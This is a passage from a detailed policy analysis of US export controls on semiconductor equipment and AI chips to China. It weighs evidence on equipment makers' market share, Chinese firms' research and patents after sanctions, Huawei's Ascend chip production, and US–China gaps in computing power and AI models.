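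The four percentages do not form a reliable series, because the sources may define equipment and domestic purchases differently. The two estimates for 2023 differ by more than five percentage points. Stockpiling also affects the domestic share. For example, Chinese factories might buy 85 units of foreign equipment and 15 of local equipment in a year of heavy stockpiling, then 60 foreign units and 20 local ones the next year. The local share would rise by two-thirds, from 15 to 25 per cent, although local suppliers' sales had grown by only a third.

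Even so, the rise is probably too large for measurement alone to explain. The institute concludes that American controls "created" it by giving Chinese suppliers a captive market. But the same article repeats Allen's finding that the complexity of each part of the industry predicts China's progress better than the controls do. If Allen is right, the controls cannot be the main reason China has progressed more on some kinds of machines than on others, though they could still have sped up the whole industry.

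The Chinese government caused some of the loss in market share, because it now requires chipmakers seeking approval for new capacity to buy at least half of the equipment from Chinese suppliers. As with its restrictions on Nvidia's chips, it might have imposed this requirement without the US controls, but the controls made the requirement easier to justify.

So far, American firms' loss of market share in China is clearer than any loss of sales. Applied Materials sold more to China in fiscal 2025 than in fiscal 2021, and Lam's Chinese sales in the quarter to September 2026 were well above their level a year earlier. Sales could grow while share fell because Chinese factories have been buying so much equipment from all suppliers. If that spending slows, growth will no longer make up for the sales American firms lose to local suppliers. Chinese suppliers may later compete with them outside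 China too. According to the R Street Institute, AMEC's etching machines have qualified for use on TSMC's 7- and 5-nanometre production lines, though qualification does not show how many TSMC buys.

### Domestic lithography

Lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, have been the hardest equipment for China to replace. The most advanced ones, which only ASML makes, use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The previous generation uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, pass the light through a film of water to print finer patterns. Chinese factories can use them to make fairly advanced chips by printing a layer in several passes.

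In July 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that a company in Shanghai had begun large-scale production of immersion DUV machines. China Daily's *US chip stocks slide on report of China's homegrown DUV lithography breakthrough* (2026) says that ASML's shares fell by more than 7 per cent on the day of the report. Shares in AMD, which sells no lithography machines, also fell by roughly 7 per cent. Much of ASML's fall was therefore probably part of a wider drop in chip shares, and its abnormal return would have been smaller than 7 per cent.

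After Chinese companies build the machines, chipmakers such as SMIC still have to install them on working production lines without a large increase in faulty chips, which can take years. The chipmakers also have a stock of older foreign DUV machines, so they can wait for the Chinese ones to improve. EUV remains out of China's reach, according to a Wall Street technology trader quoted by China Daily, a state newspaper with no obvious reason to understate Chinese progress. Xiang Ligang, the head of a Chinese technology industry alliance, expects China's lithography industry to become more competitive between 2028 and 2030.

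The 2015 plan called for domestic immersion machines before 2025. If large-scale production began in mid-2026, it came more than a year late, after the US, the Netherlands and Japan had all tightened their controls. Chinese suppliers gained ground quickly in etching and deposition. This fits Allen's view that technical difficulty matters most. The controls could still have sped up or delayed the immersion machines, because the target doesn't show when they would have arrived without controls, and Beijing may have set an unrealistic date.

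### When allies have different rules

An American equipment maker that cannot sell to a Chinese factory may lose the order to a Dutch or Japanese firm rather than a Chinese one. Bonnet and colleagues found that Dutch and Japanese exports of chipmaking machines to China rose sharply after the US controls. EconoTimes reports that Lam warned in its filing of greater exposure to foreign competition, though Lam named no competitor.

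A lost order hurts an American firm more if a competitor wins it. Lam spends about 10 per cent of its revenue on research, so a $100 million order pays for about $10 million of research. If a Japanese firm takes the order and spends the same proportion on research, Lam's research funding falls by about $20 million relative to that firm's. Tokyo Electron, which competes with Lam in etching and deposition, made more than 40 per cent of its sales in China in 2025.

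American firms have also adapted by supplying China from factories in other countries. CSIS found that the three large American firms' sales of chip equipment in China were 1.1 times United States exports of such equipment to China in 2016, 1.6 times in 2021 and 3.1 times in 2024. Industry sources told Allen that firms first moved much of this production to avoid controls that applied only to goods leaving the United States. In 2020 KLA's chief executive told investors that new rules would affect machines made in California, but that the company also had large plants in Israel and Singapore. Chinese customers have since begun to ask suppliers to ship from outside the United States and to remove American citizens from their supply chains.

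Because the companies also supply China from offshore plants, export statistics are a poor guide to their losses. The R Street Institute notes that American firms exported only about $2 billion of equipment directly to China in 2025, the least since 2017. Applied Materials alone sold more than four times as much there in its 2025 financial year, including services and display equipment. The offshore plants protected the firms' revenue, and so their ability to pay for research, but the United States lost manufacturing jobs as a result.

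Research could follow production abroad. In 2026 Applied Materials expanded manufacturing and research in Singapore with a new $500 million campus. The company gave AI demand as the reason, so the expansion is not evidence that export controls drove research out of the United States. But company accounts report worldwide research spending, so they would not reveal such a move.

### The MATCH Act

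The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, introduced in Congress in April 2026, is meant to close the gap between American and allied rules. It would ban sales of key chipmaking equipment to China and the servicing of immersion DUV machines at Chinese chipmakers. Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt matching restrictions. If they did not, the United States could apply a wider foreign direct product rule to their companies.

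The effect on an American firm would depend on what it sells now. If the United States already bars exports of a machine and Japan does not, a matching Japanese ban costs the American firm nothing directly and stops a Japanese competitor from earning money on those sales. If American firms can still export the machine, a ban by both countries costs them sales too.

ASML opposes the bill. Zhang (2026), in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, reports that Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, said in October that the bill would speed up China's development of competing machines. In July 2024 Dassen had told investors that ASML's forecasts depended on worldwide demand for wafers, not on which country produced them. The two statements are consistent only if Chinese factories would keep making the chips with Chinese machines. If production moved to Taiwan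 or South Korea, ASML would sell the machines there. Its objection is therefore strongest for simpler lithography, where China is closest to having a substitute. ASML also has an interest in keeping the Chinese market, which provides a fifth of its sales.

The R Street Institute adds that the threat against allies could backfire. Washington has leverage over ASML because the company relies on American parts and software at nearly every stage of production. But TSMC, Samsung and Intel all need ASML's machines, so cutting off those parts would hurt American chip companies too. The Biden administration threatened ASML and Tokyo Electron with the foreign direct product rule in 2024, then exempted both after negotiations. The institute also points out that one of the bill's main backers has been Micron, which competes with the Chinese memory makers the bill targets.

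Allen, who wrote before the bill existed, gives the best answer to ASML. He argues that no change in US policy would persuade China to stop replacing foreign equipment, so Washington should make replacing it as slow and expensive as it can. He gives the hypothetical example of the United States selling nuclear submarines to China. The sales would bring in money for American research, but China would copy the submarines and continue to support its own shipyards. He considers partial controls the worst choice because they provoke nearly all of the Chinese response and deliver few of the benefits.

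The submarine comparison leaves out commercial buyers. Unlike a navy, which has only one customer to satisfy, Chinese chip factories have to compete on cost and quality. In 2023 they bought at least 85 per cent of their equipment from foreign suppliers, despite years of official encouragement to buy Chinese. Allen's argument about partial controls is stronger. American firms are already less trusted in China, and they gain little in return when a Dutch or Japanese machine replaces theirs.

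Unlike a ban on new sales, a ban on servicing would affect the machines China has already stockpiled. These need spare parts and repairs, so stopping maintenance could gradually reduce their output. It would also cut off the suppliers' steadiest income and give Chinese firms a reason to learn to do the work themselves.

Chinese factories have a new reason to order early while Congress debates the bill. This may partly explain Lam's high Chinese sales in the quarter to September 2026. If so, those sales again overstate how much business American firms can expect to keep.

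## Whether the targeted country is slowed or spurred

Studies of Chinese firms seem to contradict one another, largely because they covered different controls and measured different things. In one, firms that lost access to American goods raised their research spending by half. In another, firms on the Entity List filed a tenth fewer patents. Chinese production of AI chips is a more direct test of the recent controls, which are meant to limit chips rather than patents.

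### The 2007 rule on military end uses

The largest estimated boost to Chinese research comes from a control that took effect in June 2007. It required American exporters to get a licence for certain goods if they knew, or should have known, that the goods would be used for military purposes in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security had drafted the rule to cover 77 product categories but dropped 18 after public comments.

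*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed Chinese manufacturers until 2013. It compared those that had imported at least one of the 59 controlled products before the rule with those that had imported only the dropped products.

| Outcome for importers of controlled products | Change relative to the comparison firms |
| --- | --- |
| Imports of those products from the United States | −89.5% |
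| Imports of those products from all countries | −55.4% |
| Research spending | +49.1% |
| Patent applications | +41.3% |
| Patent applications in controlled technologies | +65.1% |
| Sales | −3.4% |

Many American exporters could not tell which Chinese buyers had military ties, so they avoided risky sales. That is probably why a rule about military uses reduced imports so much.

The firms' combined research budget may have grown by much less than the 49.1 per cent figure suggests. Liu and colleagues measured spending on a scale that works like a logarithm but allows zeros, so a firm that starts doing research counts heavily even if it spends little. Suppose ten firms out of a hundred spend $10 million each on research, and a control prompts four more to spend $100,000 each. Combined spending rises by only 0.4 per cent, but an average of proportional changes could show a far larger increase.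 When the researchers matched each affected firm with a similar unaffected one, the rise in patents was statistically significant, but the rise in research spending no longer was.

Even the patent result may partly reflect a boom in electronics. Electrical machinery was one of the two largest categories of the controlled products, but not of the dropped ones. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) cites earlier research showing that Chinese makers of computers and telecoms equipment filed more patents than other industries between 2007 and 2011, and more often for strategic reasons. Liu and colleagues accounted for industry when matching firms, so the boom is unlikely to explain the whole increase. The number of patents that the Chinese office later granted also rose, which is evidence against simple copying of foreign inventions.

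### Chinese firms on the Entity List

Several newer studies follow firms that the U.S. government put on the Entity List. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, examined publicly traded manufacturers. Hayakawa and Yang studied publicly traded manufacturers and information technology firms from 2015 to 2022, and matched each listed firm with an unlisted one that had similar productivity, capital, ownership and subsidies. Cao and colleagues compared the patents of firms listed between 2013 and 2019 with those of unlisted firms that had similar patent histories. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, used company accounts from 2012 to 2024 for 149 listed firms, some privately owned.

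| Study | Research effort | Research results | Business |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hu and colleagues | Research intensity +16.6% in the next year | Little change, or a fall | – |
| Hayakawa and Yang | No significant change in spending | – | Assets −6%, subsidies +23% |
| Cao and colleagues | – | Patents −9.9%, or −14.0% adjusted for quality | – |
| Albertson and colleagues | – | – | Sales −58%, employees −33%, assets −36% |

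The first two rows can both be right, because research intensity rises when a firm shrinks but keeps its research budget. A 6 per cent fall in assets would raise the ratio of research to assets by about 6 per cent. Hayakawa and Yang suggest that this effect explains the higher ratios in earlier studies. But a 6 per cent rise would account for less than half of the 16.6 per cent increase, and Hu and colleagues also found a rise in research spending itself in one of their tests. That test did not allow for how the US government chooses its targets. Productive and heavily subsidised firms are more likely to be listed, and they might have raised their research spending anyway.

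Huawei's research spending grew more slowly after the company was listed in May 2019 than before. Hayakawa and Yang report that it spent 59.6 billion yuan on research in 2015, 101.5 billion in 2018 and 161.5 billion in 2022. Spending therefore grew by about 19 per cent a year in the three years to 2018 and about 12 per cent a year in the next four. At the earlier pace, Huawei would have spent about 206 billion yuan in 2022. Growth might have slowed without the controls too, since fast growth is hard to sustain. But Huawei's accounts do not show that the listing sped up its research, although critics of the controls often point to the increase in spending that followed.

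The two estimates for assets differ widely. The −6 per cent estimate covers only the first year after listing, at firms traded in Shanghai or Shenzhen, and was not significant under a second method. The −36 per cent estimate is an average over five years. Before they were listed, the firms studied by Albertson and colleagues averaged about 640 employees and 700 million yuan in annual sales, so the results may not apply to a giant such as Huawei. The study also does not capture business that a listed firm moved to an unlisted affiliate, so a corporate group may have lost less than its listed member did. On the other hand, it leaves out firms that stopped reporting soon after they were listed, some of which may have closed.

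Neither profits before tax nor the solvency ratio changed significantly. Albertson and colleagues conclude that listing makes Chinese firms smaller but does not usually put them out of business.

The fall in patents was concentrated in firms that had worked with American inventors. Listed firms without such partners filed no fewer patents, and in some tests they filed more. Total patents also barely fell among the most inventive tenth of firms in each industry. This suggests that losing contact with American researchers did more damage than losing American parts. The size of the fall is uncertain, since a second method used by Cao and colleagues implies a drop of about 24 per cent.

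After Washington listed an important Chinese firm, American firms in the same field that had worked with Chinese inventors also saw their patenting fall by about 23 per cent relative to those without Chinese partners. Patenting by American firms in the field as a whole did not change significantly, so some research seems to have moved between American firms instead of disappearing.

### Research that replaces what firms could have bought

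An export control can increase research and still leave the targeted firm worse off. Suppose a Chinese factory can no longer buy a control unit for $1 million, so it spends $10 million developing one that works nearly as well. Its research spending rises by $10 million and it may file several patents, but it has paid far more for a slightly worse unit. The factory benefits from this work only if its engineers go on to improve the design or use what they learned in other work.

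Han, Jiang and Mei (2026), in *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, used the frequency of citations between Chinese and American patents to measure how closely the two countries' technologies were linked. In sectors with weaker links, Chinese firms filed more patents but had lower profits, productivity and share valuations, a pattern the researchers call "reinventing the wheel". American firms responded little to weaker links.

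Subsidies are another reason to be careful with patent counts and research budgets. Hu and colleagues found that listing raised research investment partly through government subsidies, but the extra investment did not produce more innovation. Hayakawa and Yang found that subsidies increased mainly for firms facing the strictest licensing policy. State support does not reliably improve research. Han and colleagues studied a Chinese programme for strategic industries and found higher cash flow but no measurable improvement in productivity or the quality of innovation.

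The kind of firm that responds has changed too. After the 2007 rule, private firms accounted for most of the increase in research and patents. In the more recent listings covered by the poster *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, state-owned firms led the improvement in innovation among the listed companies' Chinese competitors and suppliers. Contrary to Cao and colleagues, the poster also reports more innovation at the listed companies. The two studies measure patents differently, and the poster does not report how far it adjusted for the US government's choice of targets.

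The case that controls spur innovation is stronger for suppliers. Han and colleagues found that listed firms and the firms that use their technology lost profits and innovated less, while firms in the fields that supply them became more productive and more original. Cao and colleagues found the same difference in patent counts. Under the 2007 rule, Chinese suppliers of the controlled products filed 361 per cent more patents related to those products.

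That last figure is measured from a very low base. The average supplier went from about 0.02 related patents a year to 0.09, which is roughly one every eleven years. Liu and colleagues also had to identify suppliers from 2014 tax records, seven years after the rule. A firm that had invented a good replacement by then was more likely to have won the customer and so to appear in the records, which would make the response look larger than it was. By contrast, Yu, Wang and Zhang (2022), in *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation*, found that upstream firms were among those whose innovation suffered most under Entity List controls from 2010 to 2017.

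Whether a supplier can respond depends on how hard the product is to make. Chinese firms had at least partial substitutes for the goods covered by the 2007 rule, since they kept buying some from other countries and domestic manufacturers were already working in the same industries. A chip factory that cannot buy ASML's most advanced lithography machines has no other supplier. Chinese engineers may do a great deal of research over ten years before such a machine of their own prints a commercial chip. The 2007 results are therefore a better guide to controls on ordinary components than to the rules of October 2022.

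Chinese firms do less research when they lose sales, just as critics of the controls argue American firms do. *Market Contraction and Innovation Divergence* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a 10-point increase in US tariffs on a Chinese firm's exports reduced its patent applications by about 11 per cent and its research spending by about 10 per cent. Firms that imported more of the products under US export control also filed fewer patents. But the average number of controlled products per firm rose only from 1.43 to 1.44 over the period, so this second result rests on a small number of firms.

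### How many AI chips Chinese firms make

Huawei's Ascend chips are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* includes shipment estimates for 2024 and 2025 from SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm. In 2026 the research group Epoch AI made its own estimates of Huawei's production. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* reports figures that people familiar with Huawei's plans gave to Bloomberg. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* gives a production target for Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer.

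| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All Ascend chips, SemiAnalysis via The Decoder | 507,000 | 805,000 | – |
| All Ascend chips, Epoch AI | – | 800,000 | 1.5 million |
| Ascend 910C only, Bloomberg via IEEE ComSoc | – | About 300,000 | About 600,000 |
| Cambricon's own target, Tom's Hardware | – | – | 500,000 |

The Bloomberg figures are lower because they cover one model. Bloomberg's sources also expected up to 1.6 million dies (single pieces of silicon) in 2026 across the Ascend line. Each 910C contains two dies, so that would be enough for at most 800,000 910Cs. Epoch AI's figure for 2026 matches what Huawei reportedly expects to ship, but the two are not fully independent, since half of Epoch AI's estimate comes from Huawei's reported plan to ship 750,000 of one model.

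Huawei's output of AI chips in 2024 and 2025 depended heavily on foreign parts. By SemiAnalysis' count, Huawei had got around the controls to stockpile more than 2.9 million dies made by TSMC. At two dies per chip, that would have been enough for 1.45 million chips, more than Huawei is thought to have shipped in those two years. A teardown of its 910C chip also found memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. The rise in shipments is therefore weak evidence that China had learned to make AI chips without foreign suppliers.

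In 2026 Huawei has had to rely more on Chinese factories. Epoch AI expects two-thirds of Huawei's AI chips that year to use Chinese-made memory, and the rest to use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in. The total would be nearly twice the 2025 number and equal to a quarter of the 5.9 million AI chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell.

Counting chips flatters Huawei, because each one does much less. Epoch AI converts both companies' output into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, based on the chips' rated processing power:

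- Huawei's 1.5 million chips are worth about 880,000 H100s, or 0.6 each.
- Nvidia's 5.9 million chips are worth about 23 million H100s, or 3.9 each.

By this measure Huawei produces less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, and at most 6 per cent at the extremes of Epoch AI's range. The conversion leaves out software, where Nvidia is ahead, so the practical gap is probably larger. It also leaves out Huawei's skill at linking many weak chips. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips, while Nvidia's comparable system joins 72.

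Chinese chips can dominate the Chinese market even at this level of output. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, reported that the two firms were set to gain a much larger share of AI servers as Nvidia retreated, and Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* relays an analysts' forecast. For example, if foreign supply to Chinese buyers fell from 66 units of computing power to 4 and domestic supply rose from 34 to 40, the domestic share would jump from 34 to 91 per cent, even though the total fell from 100 units to 44. The domestic share is therefore a poor measure of China's gains, though it is a good measure of Nvidia's losses.

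### Quality, yield and memory

Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950DT, has about half the processing power of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, and about the same memory speed. It has less than a sixth of the processing power of Nvidia's newer B300 and half its memory speed, but it is probably cheaper. Epoch AI assumes that the 950DT costs $20,000 and the B300 $40,000. At those prices, both chips provide the same memory speed per dollar, which matters for some uses of AI.

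The difference in processing power comes partly from manufacturing. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Without the most advanced lithography machines, SMIC has to print fine patterns in several passes, which is slower and leaves more room for error.

Yield, the proportion of dies that work, is also worse. SMIC gets substantially fewer good dies from each wafer than TSMC does on comparable processes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. JP Morgan estimates that turning a wafer into a finished Ascend chip takes about eight months, against about three for similar work at TSMC. Reliable yield percentages are harder to find, but Huawei's switch to smaller dies may reflect low yields. The 910C used two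 dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the 950 uses two of about 400.

Smaller dies help because one defect can ruin a whole die. If defects fall at random, the proportion of working dies is roughly

yield = e^(−*A* × *D*)

where *A* is the area of the die and *D* the number of defects per unit of area. Suppose there is one defect for every five square centimetres. About 26 per cent of the larger dies would then work, and about 45 per cent of the smaller ones. Huawei would get 1.7 times as much working silicon from each wafer, but every die would have less room for processing. Epoch AI thinks this is the likely reason for the change.

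Poor yield is probably no longer the main limit on Huawei's output. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. A standard wafer has room for about 140 of the smaller dies. To supply 1.5 million two-die chips a year, SMIC would need about 4,000 wafers a month if 45 per cent of the dies worked, and about 9,000 if 20 per cent did. Huawei's phone chips and Cambricon's AI chips compete for the same capacity, so Cambricon could run short of wafers even when Huawei does not.

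The tighter limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor. At the start of 2026, CXMT, China's largest memory maker, could not produce enough HBM for hundreds of thousands of chips. Huawei therefore made two versions of its 950 chip. The 950PR apparently uses slower, more plentiful memory and handles the stage of running an AI model that least needs fast memory, while the 950DT uses HBM.

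This shortage weakens ITIF's argument that American controls help Chinese competitors by giving them customers. In September 2026 Huawei acknowledged that it could not make enough chips to meet demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). A company that already sells everything it can make does not produce more when it gains a customer. For now, the lack of foreign memory and machines holds Huawei back more than the lost competition from Nvidia helps it. The extra demand still lets Huawei and its suppliers charge more and invest with less risk, which could raise production in later years.

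### The first years of a control and the later ones

Most of the evidence covers the first two or three years after controls are imposed, and most of it points to harm or no change. Cao and colleagues found fewer patents in data that ended soon after the large listings of 2019. Hayakawa and Yang found no increase in research spending in the year of listing or the year after. Albertson and colleagues found that sales at listed firms fell by 35 per cent in the first year. The exception is the 2007 rule. Within two years of it, more firms reported doing research.

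Early evidence can also miss damage because a firm that has stockpiled parts keeps producing until they run out. Hayakawa and Yang found that firms whose licence applications Washington reviewed case by case built up their inventories after being listed. Huawei's stock of TSMC dies and Korean memory supported its output for longer than a typical study would follow the firm. The controls therefore reduced its production in 2024 and 2025 less than they would have without the stock.

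There is less evidence for later years, and it is more divided. Under the 2007 rule, the increase in patents lasted at least six years and grew over time. Yu and colleagues found that controls reduced innovation at first but eventually pushed Chinese firms to develop more of their own technology. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List Sanctions on Independent Innovation* (Li, 2024) studied publicly traded computer and communications firms from 2013 to 2021 and also found mostly short-term harm that was fading quickly. Its data end only two years after the Huawei listing, which is too soon to tell whether a recovery will last.

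Albertson and colleagues found that the loss of sales, by contrast, deepened from 35 per cent in the first year to 82 per cent in the fifth, and the loss of jobs from 17 to 64 per cent. The fifth-year figures come only from firms that Washington listed before 2020, so the increase may partly reflect which firms remain in the sample. Intangible assets, which include patents, began to recover in the fourth year, so a firm can regain some of its ability to invent while its business keeps shrinking.

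No study yet follows firms for long enough after October 2022 to show the later effects of the chip rules, so only forecasts are available. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have about 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Huawei in 2028, down from 73 times in 2026, as Chinese memory factories expand. But it also expects Nvidia to get about nine times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte by then, up from nearly three times. Multiplying the two 2028 ratios implies that Huawei, using only Chinese-made HBM, would produce about 1 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it could get at home, the figure would be about 11 per cent.

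These percentages compare Huawei with a fast-growing competitor, so they can stay low even while Huawei's production rises quickly. They are also based on both companies keeping roughly to their plans. Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960, is due on the market in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), and Peddie reports that Huawei has already moved the version for training AI models three quarters earlier than planned.

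Huawei's main hope for the longer term is a technique it calls LogicFolding, which stacks layers of circuits to make up for SMIC's coarser printing. Epoch AI expects the first Ascend chip that uses it to arrive in 2030, two years after Nvidia is due to ship stacked chips made with a much finer process. Because Huawei cannot buy the best machines, it has more reason to develop the technique, so the controls may well have spurred this research. If it works, Chinese chips will improve without those machines, but Huawei will have spent years on a problem that Nvidia could partly avoid by ordering from TSMC.

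## What this means for the length of a lead in AI

AI companies benefit from chip research only when they can buy the resulting chips, usually some years later, and use them to run experiments, train models and serve customers. A cut in research at American chip firms would therefore affect American AI models only after a delay. The effect on the models would also be smaller than the effect on the chips, because models depend on other things too.

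AI companies can gain computing power from more chips as well as faster ones. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips at 16-bit arithmetic, which AI uses heavily, has doubled every 1.43 years, or grown about 62 per cent a year. Worldwide AI computing power has multiplied by about 3.3 each year since 2022, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. These figures imply that each year AI companies had about twice as many chips as the year before, each 1.6 times as fast. Faster chips therefore supplied about two-fifths of the growth, measured in logarithms because the two factors multiply.

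American AI labs earn their money from models, so they do not depend on chip sales to China. *America and China* (2026), Dan Wang's essay for the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency, notes that these labs can earn far more than Chinese labs and use the money to attract researchers, many of them from China.

Chips that export controls keep at home may even help these labs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew from the equivalent of 386,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2024 to 1.7 million in 2025, and that about half of it went to research and training. Extra chips would probably go to large American companies, since five of them owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count.

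The gain at home is small compared with what China would gain from the same chips. The 600,000 H200 chips that sat in Hong Kong in November 2026 have about the processing power of 600,000 H100s. That is about 3 per cent of what Epoch AI expected Nvidia to sell that year, but more than a fifth of the 2.7 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates China has.

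### A simple model

The effect of a research cut on the home country's progress can be written as

loss of pace = cut in research spending × response

where the response is the percentage by which progress slows when research spending falls by 1 per cent. Take ITIF's 24 per cent cut under full decoupling and assume a response of 0.5:

- Progress slows by 0.24 × 0.5 = 12 per cent.
- After five years, or 60 months, the home country is 60 × 0.12 = 7.2 months behind its counterfactual.

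With the 2.4 per cent cut in ITIF's Entity List scenario, the delay after five years is about three weeks.

Nobody has measured the response for AI chips, but economists have used or estimated similar quantities elsewhere. *Innovation, Reallocation, and Growth*, a 2018 model of American firms by Acemoglu, Akcigit and colleagues, uses 0.5. Bloom, Jones and colleagues assume in their main calculations in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that progress is proportional to research effort, which is a response of 1. The later of the two drug-industry studies discussed earlier gives 0.23. This is the response to market size rather than research spending, but it can stand in here because sales and research fall by the same percentage in ITIF's model.

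| Response | Delay in chips after five years, 24% cut | Resulting delay in computing power | Delay in chips after five years, 2.4% cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.23 | 3.3 months | 1.3 months | 10 days |
| 0.5 | 7.2 months | 2.9 months | 3 weeks |
| 1 | 14.4 months | 5.8 months | 6 weeks |

The third column assumes that companies still buy as many chips as they otherwise would. In the middle row, those chips are about 25 per cent slower than they would be without the cut. Companies would make up that shortfall in about three months if computing power grew at its usual rate. New models could be delayed by less than that, because better training methods also improve models. But labs need computing power to test new methods, so a shortage can slow that work too.

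The table is an illustration, and the real delay could be longer or shorter. If equipment makers also did less research, factories might turn out fewer chips, and the delay in computing power would come closer to the delay in chips. But research takes time to reach a product. If that takes two years, only three of the five years count, and the 7.2-month delay falls to 4.3 months. The 24 per cent cut is also far larger than any cut visible in company accounts so far.

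If export controls slow American progress by 12 per cent, they must slow Chinese progress by more than that for the American lead to grow. Some of China's slowdown could result from America's, because Chinese companies that smuggle or rent American chips would also wait longer for better ones.

### The gap in computing power

Estimates of the American advantage in computing power range from about 5:1 to 9:1, partly because researchers count different things. For each ratio, the last column below shows how long the smaller side would take to grow to the larger side's present level.

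| Source | Comparison | Ratio | Equivalent in years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, May 2025 | AI computing clusters in each country | About 5 to 1 | 1.3 |
| Freedom Frequency, November 2026 | Each country's computing capacity | About 7 to 1 | 1.6 |
| Parrack, October 2026 | Each country's AI computing power | About 9 to 1 | 1.8 |
| Somala and Bye, September 2026 | Nvidia's production and Huawei's | About 25 to 1 | 3.5 |

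The nine-to-one estimate comes from *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), a paper for the research group Forethought. The last row comes from *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye 2026), Epoch AI's summary of the production forecasts discussed earlier. That row compares new chips, not the total each country holds, so it needs a different growth rate. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You estimates that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Growth was faster in 2023, so 3.5 years is probably somewhat too long.

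Production is more lopsided than the totals because China also has foreign chips, which it buys legally, smuggles or rents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reached its figure of 2.7 million by adding up shipments, reported smuggling, domestic production and an estimate of access to Western cloud services. A colleague who hadn't seen that figure then estimated how much computing power Chinese AI companies need and got 2.8 million. The second ChinaTalk article warns that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

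Rented computing power is the largest unknown. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, an online post, gives a range from 670,000 to about 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is the capacity that might be left over in American clouds after US labs' own use, so it shows the most Chinese companies could rent, not how much they do rent. If they rented that much, most of the American advantage would disappear. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule on remote access targets these rentals.

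The gap in computing power is wider between individual sites than between national totals. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate that Huawei's flagship AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Cottier and Bye expect the Huawei site to remain far behind until at least 2028. A lab that wants to train one very large model may care more about the biggest site it can use than about the national total.

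Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated the gap that the rules create between the best Nvidia chip and the best one China may buy. The recent policy change reduced it from a factor of 23.6 to 3.54, presumably because the United States began to license the H200. If these ratios refer to 16-bit arithmetic, they correspond to about 6.5 and 2.6 years of progress at the rate the researchers found.

Those figures describe what the rules allow, which can be very different from what Chinese companies have. A company can make up for slower chips by buying more of them, though it then spends more on electricity and equipment, and smuggled chips can exceed the threshold. Permission to buy the H200 is also of little use to a Chinese lab now that Nvidia has stopped shipping it.

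### The gap in models

The gap in models is shorter than the gap in computing power, and its size depends heavily on the tests. The US government's evaluation centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), treats models like students taking the same exam. It estimates an ability *θ* for each model and a difficulty *δ* for each task, so that

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *δ*)))

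It then compares a Chinese model's ability with the trend among American ones. In a May 2026 evaluation, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was about eight months behind. GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in that comparison, scored 460 points higher on CAISI's scale. With that difference, GPT-5.5 would succeed more than 90 per cent of the time on a task where DeepSeek's model succeeds half the time.

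In DeepSeek's own results, the same model performed about as well as American models that were only about two months old. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that were not public, which makes it harder for a developer to prepare a model for them.

| Source | Chinese models | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best available at each time | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
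| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 in cyber skills |
| Mowshowitz, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | At least 4 months, probably 6 |
| Freedom Frequency, November 2026 | Leading labs | 6 to 9 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

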